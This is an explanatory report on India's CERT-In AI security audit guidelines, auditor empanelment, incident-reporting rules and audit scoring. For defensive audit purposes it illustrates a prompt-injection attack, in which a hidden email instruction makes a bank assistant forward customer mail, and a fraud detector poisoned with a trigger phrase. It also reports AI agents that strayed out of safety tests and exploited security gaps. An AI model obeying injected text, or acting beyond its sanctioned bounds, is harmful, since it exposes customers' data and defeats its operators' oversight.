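# AI security audits and continuous monitoring under CERT-In's November 2026 guidelines

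## CERT-In, security audits and the November 2026 guidelines

The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security Auditing Guidelines* set out how organisations in India should audit the security of their AI systems. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cybersecurity agency under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, issued them on 4 November 2026 for government bodies and private organisations. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026), every AI system, whatever its sector, must go into one of four risk tiers: low, moderate, high or critical. An audit must cover nine domains, including data quality, model risk and bias. Between audits, organisations must continuously monitor systems in use to notice faults, attacks and changes as they happen. They must keep logs, the time-stamped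 records software produces as it runs, for 180 days and report AI-related security incidents to CERT-In within six hours.

The title comes from CERT-In's website, which lists the document beside the agency's *Advisories*, but the details of the contents come from the press. Business Standard quoted CERT-In directly in two places and paraphrased the rest. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) added that small firms and startups get no exemption if their systems are high-risk or critical. Words such as "must" and "all" need some caution because a short news story can easily omit a condition that the original attaches to a requirement.

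### The agency and its powers

CERT-In coordinates India's response to cyberattacks. India Code, the official statute database, lists a government notification on CERT-In's establishment dated 27 February 2003. Its present authority comes from section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000, India's main law on electronic records and computer crime. The section, reproduced in lawx.in's *Section 70B of The Information Technology Act, 2000*, requires the central government to appoint CERT-In as the national agency for incident response and give it a Director General and staff.

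Under the section, CERT-In collects, analyses and circulates information on cyber incidents. It also forecasts incidents, sends out alerts, takes emergency measures, and coordinates the response when several organisations are involved. It issues guidelines, advisories, vulnerability notes and white papers on security practice, and the government can prescribe further functions. The government added detail in the 2013 CERT-In Rules, which it notified on 16 January 2014. The Indian law firm AZB & Partners (2025) pointed out that these rules require CERT-In to provide services related to information security assurance and audits.

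CERT-In can issue guidelines and give orders. According to AZB & Partners, section 70B lets it call for information and give directions to service providers, data centres, companies and intermediaries (businesses that carry or host other people's data). CERT-In used that power in April 2022, when it ordered organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours. It called the November 2026 document "guidelines", and Hindustan Times reported that the document does not identify the legal provision it was issued under, a start date, or any consequence for organisations that ignore it.

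India does not yet have a comprehensive AI law (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). The government has instead published frameworks, including the AI governance guidelines that CERT-In's parent ministry released in November 2025. These frameworks work alongside the existing rules on cybersecurity and data protection.

Most of CERT-In's work has little to do with writing audit rules. ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026) reports what a government minister told the lower house of parliament about this work in July 2026. The agency uses AI-driven systems to detect malicious internet domains and has run exercises with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations. A certification programme, CSPAI, now teaches AI security to professionals. Some industries have their own response teams. The government's press office, PIB, describes a finance team that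 operates under CERT-In and a power-sector team whose duties include making sure that cybersecurity audits take place.

### What a security audit is

A security audit is a structured examination of an organisation's systems, usually by someone outside it. The organisation being examined is called the auditee. In India, the auditor often comes from a panel of firms that CERT-In has vetted.

When a bank wants an audit of its online payment service, for example, it first agrees on the scope with the auditor. They decide which servers, applications and offices the audit covers, what kinds of test the auditor may run, and when. This step is at least as important as the testing, because if the bank leaves an old server off the list, its customers can't learn anything about that server from a clean report.

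The auditor then gathers evidence, such as written policies, configuration files, lists of who can log in to what, logs and interviews with staff. Much of this work is comparing two records. For example, the bank's policy may require it to close an employee's account the day they leave. The auditor compares the list of people who left last year with the list of active accounts and looks for names on both.

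Testing goes further than reviewing documents, because a system can have faults even when its documents are in order. In a vulnerability scan, the auditor runs a program that checks the bank's software against a catalogue of known flaws. In a penetration test, a specialist tries to break in with the bank's permission and records how far the attempt got.

The auditor turns the results into findings. A useful finding identifies the weakness, shows the evidence for it and rates its severity, so that the bank knows what to repair first. The bank is responsible for repairs, and once it believes it has fixed the problem, the auditor repeats the original test to see whether the weakness has gone. A legal commentary on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' articles, describes the same cycle, from scoping to follow-up verification, in CERT-In's general audit policy of July 2025.

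The same commentary describes the auditor's assessment as "point-in-time". An audit describes a system as it stood during the audit. If an engineer opens a new route into the payment service a week later, the report no longer matches the current system, and with yearly audits it could stay out of date for most of a year.

Monitoring helps an organisation detect breaches sooner. Staff collect logs from their systems, decide what normal activity looks like, and set up alerts for departures from it, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or a sudden bulk download at three in the morning. According to Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026), CERT-In warned in October 2026 of attacks by AI agents, and most of the companies they targeted did not know that anyone had breached their networks.

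An advisory that CERT-In issued on 20 November 2026 describes a case that a narrow audit could miss. Attackers altered the business records that determine who gets paid, or the approval relationships behind them, and then let the ordinary payment process run. Such a payment can pass the usual checks because the payment software is working as intended. An auditor who tested only that software might have found nothing to report. Checking whether each change to a supplier's record was authorised might have caught the attack.

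Monitoring is also limited, because staff can only watch what their systems record. If nobody switched on logging for the supplier database, no alert will come from it, and it is an auditor's job to find that omission. Another Mondaq article, on CERT-In's May 2026 guidance about AI-assisted attacks, lists "continuous monitoring" and "continuous audit" side by side, but more of one does not make up for a lack of the other, because an organisation normally monitors itself, while the value of an audit depends heavily on the auditor's independence.

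### Why AI systems need further checks

Everything above applies to an AI system, because it runs on servers, is protected by passwords and depends on ordinary software. But Business Standard quotes CERT-In as saying that neither ethical principles nor "conventional cybersecurity controls" are enough by themselves.

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, and an auditor can read them. To build a machine-learning model, developers instead run a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit example data. If the bank trains a model on twenty years of its own loan decisions, and its loan officers used to turn down applicants from certain districts, the model may reproduce that pattern. A code review will not find it, because no line of code contains the rule "reject this district". The auditor has to examine the data, or give the model pairs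 of applications that differ only in the address and compare the results.

Testing a model by its outputs also gives weaker assurance than one might expect. Suppose an auditor puts 300 randomly chosen customer questions to the bank's chat assistant and gets no harmful answers. The true failure rate could still be 1 per cent, because an assistant with that rate would pass the test about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). If it handled 50,000 questions a day, it would fail about 500 times a day. Failures would be more frequent under attack, because attackers choose questions to provoke them.

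Attackers can instead use prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows their instructions rather than its operator's. This works because the language models behind chat assistants and similar systems receive the operator's instructions, the user's question and any documents as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier separating instructions from content. Suppose the bank's assistant summarises incoming email for staff. A fraudster sends a message with a hidden instruction, written in white letters on a white background, to forward the last ten customer emails to an outside address. The employee sees a harmless enquiry, but the assistant also processes the hidden instruction and, if it can send mail, may carry it out.

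Programmers solved a similar problem in database software by sending commands and data through separate channels. Language models have no equally complete fix. Developers can train a model to resist hostile instructions and can filter its inputs, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. An auditor therefore needs to test the system with hostile text and work out what the assistant could do if an attack succeeded. An assistant that can summarise mail but not send it poses much less risk than one that can do both.

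Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker corrupts the examples the model learns from. For example, the bank might retrain its fraud detector every month on recent payments, using customers' own reports of which ones were genuine. A gang could open a few hundred accounts, make small transfers with an odd phrase in the reference line, and confirm each one as genuine. After some months the model would learn to treat the phrase as a sign of safety, and the gang could use it on a large theft without ever breaking into a server. A standard accuracy test would probably miss the problem, because almost no honest customer uses the phrase and the detector's overall accuracy would barely change.

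Catching it requires finding out where the training data came from and who could influence that data. This is one practical reason why the November guidelines, as reported by Business Standard, require training data, configurations, prompts and system changes to be traceable and independently verifiable throughout the system's life.

AI models are also harder to repair. The bank can fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code. For AI models, *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, directs auditors to check that the repair is made at the right level, which may mean retraining the model, curating its data or changing who has access to it. Retraining can alter behaviour unrelated to the original finding, so the re-check at the end of the audit must cover more than the failed test.

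A model can also get worse without an attack or any change to the system. This is called model drift, and it happens over time as the data the model receives departs from the data its developers built it on. Suppose the fraud detector catches 90 of every 100 fraudulent payments when the auditor tests it in January. By September, criminals have moved from stolen cards to telephone scams that persuade customers to transfer the money themselves. The detector was trained on few such cases and now catches only 60 in 100. The January audit was correct, and only monitoring would reveal the fall. Even then there would be a delay, because the bank may not learn for weeks which payments were fraudulent. The bank can get a quicker but rougher warning by monitoring the inputs. If the mix of payments no longer resembles the training data, the model's old test results are less reliable.

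The last difference is in what a system can do. An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. If a chat assistant gives a bad answer, a person may still notice it, but an agent may already have acted on its mistake and gone on to the next step. CERT-In warned in October 2026 that some of the AI agents behind recent intrusions had strayed out of AI companies' own safety tests (Hindustan Times, *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged*, 2026). No criminal was directing these agents, but they exploited the same kind of old, well-known security gaps as criminals' agents did.

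This shifts much of an auditor's work from checking an agent's answers to checking its permissions: which accounts it can use, how much it can spend, which actions need a person's approval, and whether anyone can stop it halfway through a task. Permissions also determine how much damage the other weaknesses can do. The hidden instruction in the fraudster's email is a nuisance to an assistant that only writes summaries, but it could make an agent with access to the bank's payment system transfer money.

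## Up to 2022: the auditor panel and the six-hour reporting rule

CERT-In had been approving private security auditors for years before it issued its AI audit guidelines. It had also had binding rules on incident reports and logs since 2022, and the guidelines have the same six-hour and 180-day limits as those rules.

### Why CERT-In keeps a panel

An auditor learns where a ministry's network is weak, so the ministry needs a firm that is both competent and trustworthy. Most ministries are poorly placed to judge either quality. In October 2019, CERT-In wrote to government departments that it keeps a list of auditors to help them and the critical sectors get their systems audited. According to the letter, circulated in the Department of Telecommunications' *IT Security auditing requirements of Government organizations and critical sectors* (2019), firms first demonstrate their technical skills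 to CERT-In, and the Ministry of Home Affairs vets their credentials.

The year of the first panel is not confirmed. CERT-In began operating in 2004, and its file on empanelment, the official word for placing a firm on the panel, has a 2004 number, which suggests an early start.

In its guidelines for applicants, CERT-In (2020) noted that security compliance is mandatory in the critical sectors and that government directives or regulations allow only empanelled firms to audit it. Public bodies also use the panel to screen contractors. When the telecom regulator TRAI (2025) checked 29 firms against its eligibility criteria, CERT-In empanelment was first on the list, and all 29 had it.

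Under the 2019 letter, government bodies that chose an auditor from the panel still had to get clearance from the Ministry of Home Affairs before hiring a non-Indian firm. They also had to have every auditor sign a non-disclosure agreement and, where feasible, keep the audit data and the report on government premises.

### How a firm gets on the panel

The steps below come from version 7 of the procedure, which CERT-In published in January 2020, and some details may have changed since. An applicant needs at least five technical staff who can test systems for security flaws, and people with a recognised qualification such as Certified Information Systems Auditor. It must have carried out at least five security audits, preferably two of them in the past year. CERT-In prefers three years of experience but does not insist on it. Startups and small firms can ask CERT-In to relax only the experience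 requirement, although CERT-In can relax any qualification in exceptional cases.

Applications open from July to September each year and cost 5,000 rupees. The firm then goes through four steps and a background check:

1. **Documents.** The firm sends an application form, a background verification certificate, a consent form and a signed undertaking on its conduct. It also describes its last five audits from the past three years and encloses two of the reports. These must be real reports, with nothing masked except financial information. A firm cannot plead a confidentiality agreement with its client, because CERT-In offers to sign a non-disclosure undertaking of its own.
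2. **Offline test.** CERT-In sends two virtual images, which are copies of whole computer systems that the firm can run on its own machines. They contain applications with known flaws, and the firm must report at least 90 per cent of them.
3. **Online test.** The firm attacks a test system over the internet while CERT-In announces challenges in real time on a chat channel. The pass mark is again 90 per cent.
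4. **Interview.** A technical committee meets the firm's audit team in Delhi or Bangalore and may ask it to explain flaws and how an attacker would exploit them. The team must include technical staff whom the firm named in its application, which should make it harder to pass the tests with borrowed experts.

A government agency then checks the background of the firm and its technical staff. If the agency withholds clearance, CERT-In will not empanel the firm, whatever its test results.

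CERT-In marks each report against a master list of flaws drawn up before the test. Every flaw on the list counts equally, whether its severity is low, medium or high. In a test with 20 flaws, a firm must find 18 to pass, so it could pass after missing the two most dangerous flaws but fail after missing three trivial ones. Firms get no marks for finding flaws that are not on the list.

A court case shows how this works. Trusted Info Systems, which had offered security audits since 2002 and had been on the panel since 2016, took the online test in September 2020 to renew its place. It reported 382 vulnerabilities, including 13 of the 20 on CERT-In's list, and scored 65 per cent. On its second attempt, in January 2021, it reported 398 and scored 70 per cent. Firms get two attempts at each test and must then wait a year before applying again as new candidates.

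The company sued and asked to see the master list. It argued that CERT-In had marked it down for flaws in the operating system, which it considered outside the scope of the test. CERT-In denied widening the scope and said it reuses its test systems for three years, so anyone who had seen the list could pass. The judge accepted this in the Delhi High Court's *Trusted Info Systems Private Limited v. Indian Computer Emergency Response Team* (2023). He also cited security, because CERT-In compiles the list partly from flaws found in real audits of government bodies. He found no sign of bias, deferred to the experts and dismissed the case. The secrecy is reasonable for a test that CERT-In wants to reuse, but a firm that fails has no way to check its mark.

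Approval lasts three years, with the same end date for every firm in an intake. In CERT-In's example, firms that join on 1 July 2021 and 1 August 2021 both stay on the panel until 30 June 2024. A firm renewing its approval skips the documents and the offline test but must pass the online test and the interview again.

CERT-In publishes the panel on its website, and clients choose from it freely. Each firm must file "snapshot information" with the agency, including the technical staff it has available, and keep it up to date. It is not confirmed how much of this appears in each public entry. The list can also lag behind the approvals. According to Trusted Info Systems, it grew from 33 firms after the September 2020 test to 96 by late July 2021, with no further test after January. Delhi High Court records show that CERT-In said some firms had been slow to send in their details and government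 clearances took time.

The tests measure how well a firm finds known flaws in conventional software and networks. The 2020 procedure does not test whether a firm can audit an AI model.

### How CERT-In supervises and removes firms

The auditee chooses a firm, agrees a price and pays it. CERT-In does not assign audits, is not a party to the contracts and does not receive the work, so it relies on reports, spot checks and client feedback to judge quality.

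In its rules for empanelled firms, CERT-In (2018) asked for a quarterly report giving the number of audits, the sectors covered, the main findings and any new areas in which clients wanted audits. In the 2020 procedure, it asked for a "bi-monthly" list of ongoing and completed audits, with dates. Legality Simplified's *Strengthening Cybersecurity* summarises later recommendations that firms submit audit reports and metadata about them on time.

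CERT-In can also check a firm's work by analysing a sample of it, sending an expert to watch an audit or asking the client's opinion. Under the 2018 rules, it can join the audit team and demand information about any project from the firm's time on the panel. For government and critical-sector audits, the firm must send staff it has declared to CERT-In, and CERT-In may verify this with the client.

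If a firm's work is poor, CERT-In can let the firm correct it and show evidence of the correction, or it can temporarily withdraw or suspend the firm's place on the panel. A complaint about a firm's competence can also lead to a special round of the practical test. The 2020 procedure has no separate process for permanently expelling a firm, but a firm that fails at renewal loses its place, as Trusted Info Systems did.

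This supervision can miss poor audits, because a client that paid for an audit to satisfy a regulator may be happy with a quick, lenient report and has little reason to complain to CERT-In. Random checks would catch some of these cases, but neither document sets a minimum number.

Under the 2018 rules, a firm may state that CERT-In has empanelled it to provide security audits, but it needs written permission to use CERT-In's logo or describe the relationship in any other words. It must also compensate CERT-In for any claims that third parties bring over the firm's work. Empanelment is therefore evidence that a firm passed CERT-In's tests within roughly the past three years, but it does not make CERT-In answerable for a particular audit.

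### What the 2022 Directions require

Unlike the panel, which covers auditors, the 2022 Directions apply to the organisations that run systems, whether or not they are being audited. CERT-In issued the Directions on 28 April 2022 under section 70B(6), which gives it the power to issue orders, and they took effect 60 days later. CERT-In explained in the preamble to its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) that the information it needed to investigate incidents was sometimes missing or hard to get. Before the Directions, organisations only had to report incidents "within a reasonable time", according to Hunton's *India to Require Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Within Six Hours*.

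The Directions replaced this with six hours, counted from when an organisation notices an incident or is told about it. If an intruder copies a bank's customer records on Monday and staff discover this at 2 p.m. on Thursday, the bank has until 8 p.m. that day to tell CERT-In by email, phone or fax. If a security researcher had warned the bank at 9 a.m. that day, the deadline would have been 3 p.m.

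Many organisations keep their data on another company's servers, so it may not be obvious who should report an incident. CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (May 2022) says that any organisation that notices the incident must report it. Organisations cannot transfer this duty by contract, and a confidentiality clause does not exempt them from it.

Organisations must also enable logging on all their information and communication systems and keep the logs securely for a rolling 180 days. They must supply the logs when they report an incident or when CERT-In orders them to. The FAQs advise recording failed events as well as successful ones. A successful login after 400 failures, for example, suggests that someone was guessing passwords, but a log of successful events alone would not show this.

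The Directions require organisations to keep these logs "within the Indian jurisdiction". The FAQs, however, allow copies abroad as long as the organisation can produce them for CERT-In in a reasonable time. But under the next FAQ answer, companies that serve users in India are to maintain their logs in Indian jurisdiction, so a cautious company would keep a copy in the country.

The third duty is to synchronise clocks. Suppose an intruder logs in to the bank's network at 10:00 and copies a database at 10:02. If the login server's clock is four minutes fast, the logs will show the copying at 10:02 and the login at 10:04, and an investigator may wrongly rule out that login as the cause. Organisations must set their clocks by the time servers of the National Informatics Centre or the National Physical Laboratory, two government bodies, or by servers traceable to them. Those with systems in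 several countries may use another accurate source if its time does not deviate from theirs. They need not use Indian Standard Time, but they should record the time zone.

Each organisation must also name a contact person for CERT-In and provide whatever information or help the agency orders during an incident, in near real time if the order requires it. Data centres and providers of cloud, virtual server and virtual private network services must also keep verified customer details for at least five years after a customer leaves. Cryptocurrency businesses must keep identity and transaction records for five years.

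The duties to report, keep logs and synchronise clocks apply to service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies and government organisations, but not to individual citizens. The Internet Society (2022), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, listed cloud providers, social media platforms, search engines and online shops among those affected. The legal term for companies, "body corporate", includes sole proprietorships, so a one-person business has the same duties as a large bank. Foreign companies that serve users in India must appoint a contact person even if they have no office there.

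### Attacks on AI were already on the list

The six-hour rule applies to 20 types of incident listed in an annex, including data breaches, ransomware and attacks on payment systems. The last entry covers attacks and malicious or suspicious activities affecting systems, servers, software or applications "related to Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". Organisations have therefore had to report attacks on AI systems since mid-2022, more than four years before the AI audit guidelines.

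In its FAQs, CERT-In described the entry as covering attacks meant to make a machine-learning model malfunction, for example by feeding it deceptive data or manipulating its environment. Poisoning a bank's fraud detector fits this description, but model drift doesn't, because it isn't an attack. If an attacker uses an AI agent to break into an ordinary server, the incident belongs under another entry, such as unauthorised access, because the AI entry concerns the system under attack, not the attacker's tools.

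The FAQs also narrow the deadline. According to them, an incident on the list needs a report within six hours if it also meets one of four criteria:

- it is severe and affects public information infrastructure, such as the backbone of a network;
- it is a data breach or data leak;
- it is a large-scale or very frequent type of incident, such as intrusions into computers or websites;
- it affects people's safety.

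If a hidden instruction in an email makes the bank's AI assistant forward customers' messages to a stranger, that is a data leak, and the six-hour limit clearly applies. The case of the poisoned fraud detector is less clear, because no data has left the bank and the attack may have affected only one model. The text of the Directions would still require a report within six hours, because it doesn't make reporting depend on either of these things.

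### The penalty today

Anyone who fails to comply with the Directions, or to provide information that CERT-In has called for, can face up to one year in prison, a fine of up to one crore rupees (10 million), or both. The maximum fine was one lakh rupees (100,000) until 30 November 2023, when an increase under the Jan Vishwas Act of 2023 took effect.

The amendment to section 70B(7) kept the prison term and changed only the size of the fine. MeitY's *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023), a memo from CERT-In's parent ministry, sets the old and new versions side by side. Some commentary from that time suggested that the prison term would disappear. The law firm JSA's *Jan Vishwas Amendment Bill* (2023) described the proposal as decriminalising the offence and imposing only a monetary penalty.

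Two later laws apparently left the amount of the fine unchanged. Parliament of India's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2023* raises the fines it covers every three years, and an increase for this provision would have been due at the end of November 2026. But each increase is 10 per cent of the minimum fine, and section 70B(7) sets only a maximum, so there seems to be nothing to increase. Parliament passed a second Jan Vishwas Act in 2026, but the list of amended laws in TaxGuru's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026* does not include the Information Technology Act.

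### Objections to the six-hour limit

The international law firm Linklaters called the new rules "onerous" in the title of *India new and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations*. The firm named the six-hour deadline and the detailed logs among the new obligations. Whoever notices an incident must report it, so CERT-In can receive duplicate reports if a bank and its cloud provider both discover the same break-in.

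A more basic problem is that six hours is rarely enough to find out what happened. By then the bank may know that an unfamiliar program is running on a server, but not how it got there, what it has copied or whether it has spread. CERT-In's reporting form asks for details that the bank may not have for days. In the FAQs, the agency told organisations to send whatever information they have within six hours and the rest "within reasonable time". This makes the duty much lighter, since the first report can be little more than an alert. It also suits CERT-In's purpose, because an early, incomplete warning may still help it protect other organisations from the same attacker.

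The deadline is harder for small firms to meet. A large bank has security staff on duty at night who can write to CERT-In while their colleagues contain the attack. In a company of ten people, the one person who understands the servers has to do both. The company must also pay to store six months of logs. The FAQs contain no exemption for small firms. Later in 2022, small firms reportedly received extra time to comply, but this cannot be confirmed from the FAQs or the Directions.

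CERT-In promised to use its powers to penalise "reasonably" and only when an organisation breaks the rules deliberately. An honest company that reports an incident after nine hours is therefore unlikely to be penalised. But CERT-In also says in the FAQs that they are not a legal document and do not change the Act or the rules under it. The assurance about penalties, the four criteria and the permission to store logs abroad describe how CERT-In applies the Directions, and it could change them without any legal amendment.

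Because the six hours start only when someone notices the incident, an organisation that monitors its systems badly will have fewer incidents to report. CERT-In answered in its FAQs that organisations need suitable controls to detect incidents, but the Directions themselves don't require organisations to review the logs they must keep.

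## July 2025: a general audit policy that includes AI systems

CERT-In's 2022 Directions set out which incidents organisations must report and which logs they must keep, but did not require audits. CERT-In addressed audits separately in its *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (the 2025 audit policy), issued on 25 July 2025. The 69-page policy covers the whole audit process, from choosing an auditor to checking the fixes. It applies to computer systems in general, and AI system audits are one of the 26 types it lists.

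### Is a yearly audit compulsory?

Aryan (2025), in the Business Standard report *Cert-In Makes Annual Cybersecurity Audit Mandatory for Firms*, wrote that private and public organisations with digital systems now needed an outside audit at least once a year, and that this was the first such directive for the private sector. Das (2025), in *The New CERT-In Audit Guidelines*, an article for the compliance company Lexplosion, similarly wrote that the rules "apply across the board", from start-ups to global banks. If they are right, a ten-person company with a website would have to hire an auditor every year.

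Lawyers read the policy more narrowly. AZB & Partners' *Strengthening India’s Cyber Defence* (2025) concluded that it applies to organisations that already need an audit under another law or regulation, and to those that choose to be audited by an empanelled auditor. Lawrbit's *Comprehensive Guidelines for Cybersecurity Audits* describes the same two groups.

The wording mostly supports the lawyers. CERT-In addressed the policy to organisations that "are required to or are seeking to" evaluate their security. It defined an auditee as an organisation whose systems an empanelled firm is assessing, so a company that has never hired such a firm does not seem to be an auditee. Even for auditees, CERT-In wrote that they are "expected" to have a comprehensive audit at least once a year, and elsewhere that the audit "should" take place. It used "must" for other duties, such as auditing a major change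 to a system.

The broader reading has some support, because CERT-In called the policy "binding" on empanelled auditors and on auditees "covered under the relevant provisions", and cited its power under section 70B to issue orders backed by penalties. But it did not identify the relevant provisions, and a binding document can contain expectations as well as duties. A private company with no other reason to have an audit therefore probably has no duty to get one under this policy. A company that volunteers for a single audit becomes an auditee, and it is unclear from the policy whether it must then repeat the audit every year.

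According to AZB & Partners, businesses regulated by the Reserve Bank of India and the securities regulator SEBI must already use empanelled auditors under their own sector's rules. In its *Cyber Security and Cyber Resilience Audit of Trading Members* (2026), the National Stock Exchange of India told stockbrokers that they "shall follow" CERT-In's policy. The largest brokers, and smaller ones that offer internet or algorithmic trading, must file an audit report every six months. Most others must file once a year, and the exchange can penalise brokers that fail to file.

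### From the inventory to the certificate

Under the policy, the auditee keeps an inventory of its hardware and software and derives the audit's scope from it. For a bank's payment service, the scope should include the live system, its test and development copies, cloud services and supplier risks. The bank's internal audit team checks the scope with its chief information security officer. The audit report must give the date the inventory was last updated, so readers can tell how current the auditor's information was.

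CERT-In put some items in scope by default. Every audit must check compliance with the 2022 Directions. If a ministry's critical application handles sensitive personal data, the auditor must also work through a 282-point checklist from CERT-In's parent ministry. When a website is hosted on another company's server, the website's owner arranges an audit of its own software and data, and the server's owner is responsible for auditing the server.

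Under the policy, an auditor should not assess an application that its developers built without secure design practices, and should tell the client so in writing, with a copy to CERT-In. This rule puts pressure on developers, but it seems to work against its purpose because it could leave some of the weakest applications without an audit.

Top management approves the scope, both sides sign an engagement letter, and the auditor presents the plan to the board. The auditor needs specific written permission for tests that might interrupt a service or that involve tricking staff. CERT-In advises the auditee to tell only a few key people about the tests, because otherwise staff may tighten security just for the auditor's visit.

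Auditors are not supposed to rely on automated tools alone. A scanner can detect an outdated program, but it may miss a flaw that lets a customer raise their own transfer limit by changing a number in a request, because the server's reply looks normal. A tester who understands how the payment service should behave would try changing that number. CERT-In also wants auditors to use fuller frameworks to search for all known vulnerabilities, and it rejected short lists of common flaws, such as the OWASP Top 10 for web applications, as the standard for an audit.

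The auditor tells the auditee about critical and high-severity flaws as soon as it finds them. The report sets out the scope, methods, tools, samples, evidence and limitations. If the auditor could not access a system, the report must identify it and explain why, and CERT-In must also be told. The auditors who did the work, a reviewer from outside the team, and the head of the firm all sign the report.

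The report sets deadlines for repairs according to severity. If the bank wants to accept a flaw instead of fixing it, the head of the organisation must authorise this. The auditor retests after the repairs and only then issues the final report. At the next audit, it checks the old findings and records those still present as "repeat observations".

The lead auditor and the head of the firm sign the certificate, which should show the version of the audited software, a timestamp and a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. Months later, the bank can recalculate the hash of the software it is running to check whether it is the version the auditor tested.

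CERT-In says that developers should avoid "any code changes" after the auditor issues the certificate. Taken literally, this conflicts with the same document's advice to update software regularly, and a bank could hardly leave its payment service unpatched for a year. The policy's rules on managing changes are more workable. The auditee classifies each change as minor or major, and calling a change minor saves it money because low-risk changes go through its ordinary approval process without an audit. A system overhaul, a move to new technology or a configuration change that affects sensitive data needs an audit before it goes live.

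### How auditors score a flaw

Auditors must give each flaw two scores, one for severity and one for the likelihood that attackers will use it. They must also add a CWE number, which identifies the type of weakness, and a CVE number, which identifies a specific published flaw.

The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Its base score runs from 0 to 10 and reflects properties of the flaw that stay the same over time and across users. Two further groups of measures can adjust the score for changes over time and for an organisation's circumstances. CERT-In did not specify a CVSS version, so the example here uses version 3.1.

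Suppose an auditor finds that the bank's document server runs an outdated program with a published flaw. Any customer with a login can send a request over the internet and read every file on the server, but cannot change or delete anything. The auditor answers a series of set questions, and each answer has a fixed weight:

| Question | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| From where can someone attack? | Over a network | 0.85 |
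| How difficult is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What access does the attacker need first? | An ordinary login | 0.62 |
| Does another person have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| How much confidential data is exposed? | High impact | 0.56 |
| Can the attacker change data? | No | 0 |
| Can the attacker interrupt the service? | No | 0 |

The first four weights give a figure for how easy the flaw is to exploit, and the last three give a figure for the damage. This version of the formula applies when the damage stays within the system that contains the flaw:

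- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] ≈ 3.60

The sum is about 6.43, and CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 6.5. According to PentesterLab's *Security Glossary*, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium and those from 7.0 to 8.9 are high. If the attacker needed no login, the third weight would be 0.85 instead of 0.62 and the score would rise to 7.5. The auditor would then have to tell the bank immediately instead of waiting to include the flaw in the report.

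The other score comes from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* describes it as a daily estimate of the probability that someone will observe exploitation of the flaw in the next 30 days. If the flaw on the document server has an EPSS score of 0.30, that means a 30 per cent chance of observed attacks somewhere in the world, not on this bank in particular. If another flaw scores 9.8 for severity but only 0.002 on EPSS, the bank might reasonably repair the medium-severity flaw on the document server first. CERT-In gave no formula for combining the two scores, so the bank has to use its judgement.

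An EPSS score can change overnight, and a new version of the model can change it even when nothing has happened to the flaw. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* (2026) reported that version 5 scored 0.633 on a test of how well it ranked flaws that attackers had exploited, up from 0.514 for version 4. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025. An auditor comparing this year's scores with last year's therefore needs to know which version produced each.

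EPSS also covers only flaws that have a CVE number. The transfer-limit flaw in the bank's own software would normally have neither a CVE number nor an EPSS score, because nobody has published it. But CERT-In asked for a CVE number for every vulnerability in the report and made no exception for custom software.

### The auditor's duties

To keep auditors independent of their clients, CERT-In says that payment should not depend on whether the findings are favourable, or on the submission or approval of a closure report, which confirms that the auditee has dealt with every finding. A firm has a conflict of interest if it audits controls it installed or is also responsible for the repairs. If a client pressures the auditor, the auditor should report this to CERT-In.

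The National Stock Exchange of India is stricter. A broker may not use an auditor that has done consulting work for it in the past two years. After three consecutive years with the same auditor, a broker must switch and wait two years before going back. CERT-In's general policy does not require rotation.

The rule that a firm may send only staff it has declared to CERT-In now applies to audits in general. Firms should not use freelancers, interns, new graduates, moonlighters, outside consultants or employees working out their notice. The firm runs background checks on its staff, and the auditee should interview the team, verify their qualifications and inspect their identity documents. These rules make it harder for a firm to win a contract on the strength of its experts and then send someone else. They could also complicate AI audits, because a conventional security firm without a machine-learning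 specialist cannot simply bring in an outside consultant.

Audit data should stay on systems in India, and auditors must encrypt it on their laptops. When the project ends, the firm should wipe the laptops so that no known forensic method can recover the data, and give the client a certificate confirming this. The firm may keep the report but no other client data. But under a separate clause, the firm keeps data for one year if the contract does not specify a period, so a careful client would specify one.

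The auditing firm must send CERT-In information about the audit within five days of finishing it, and must warn the client beforehand that the agency will receive the report. Under the older rules, firms filed only periodic summaries and lists, so CERT-In now sees their work in much more detail. Clients may be less happy with the change, because every audit checks compliance with the 2022 Directions, and a company that volunteers for one could give evidence of its missing logs to the agency that enforces the logging rule. CERT-In promised to keep the data confidential and listed training, benchmarks and quality control as uses, but it also allowed for other measures "as may be required".

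Poor work can lead to four levels of sanction:

| Sanction | Examples of what leads to it |
|---|---|
| Watch list, with a warning and a written commitment | A first adverse report involving no more than two missed flaws; findings that the auditor did not close properly |
| Suspension | Several reports of missed flaws; problems that appear soon after the audit |
| Removal from the panel | Malpractice; substandard service; failure to cover the agreed scope |
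| Legal action | Breach of trust; breaking into a client's systems; deliberate damage |

### The auditee's duties

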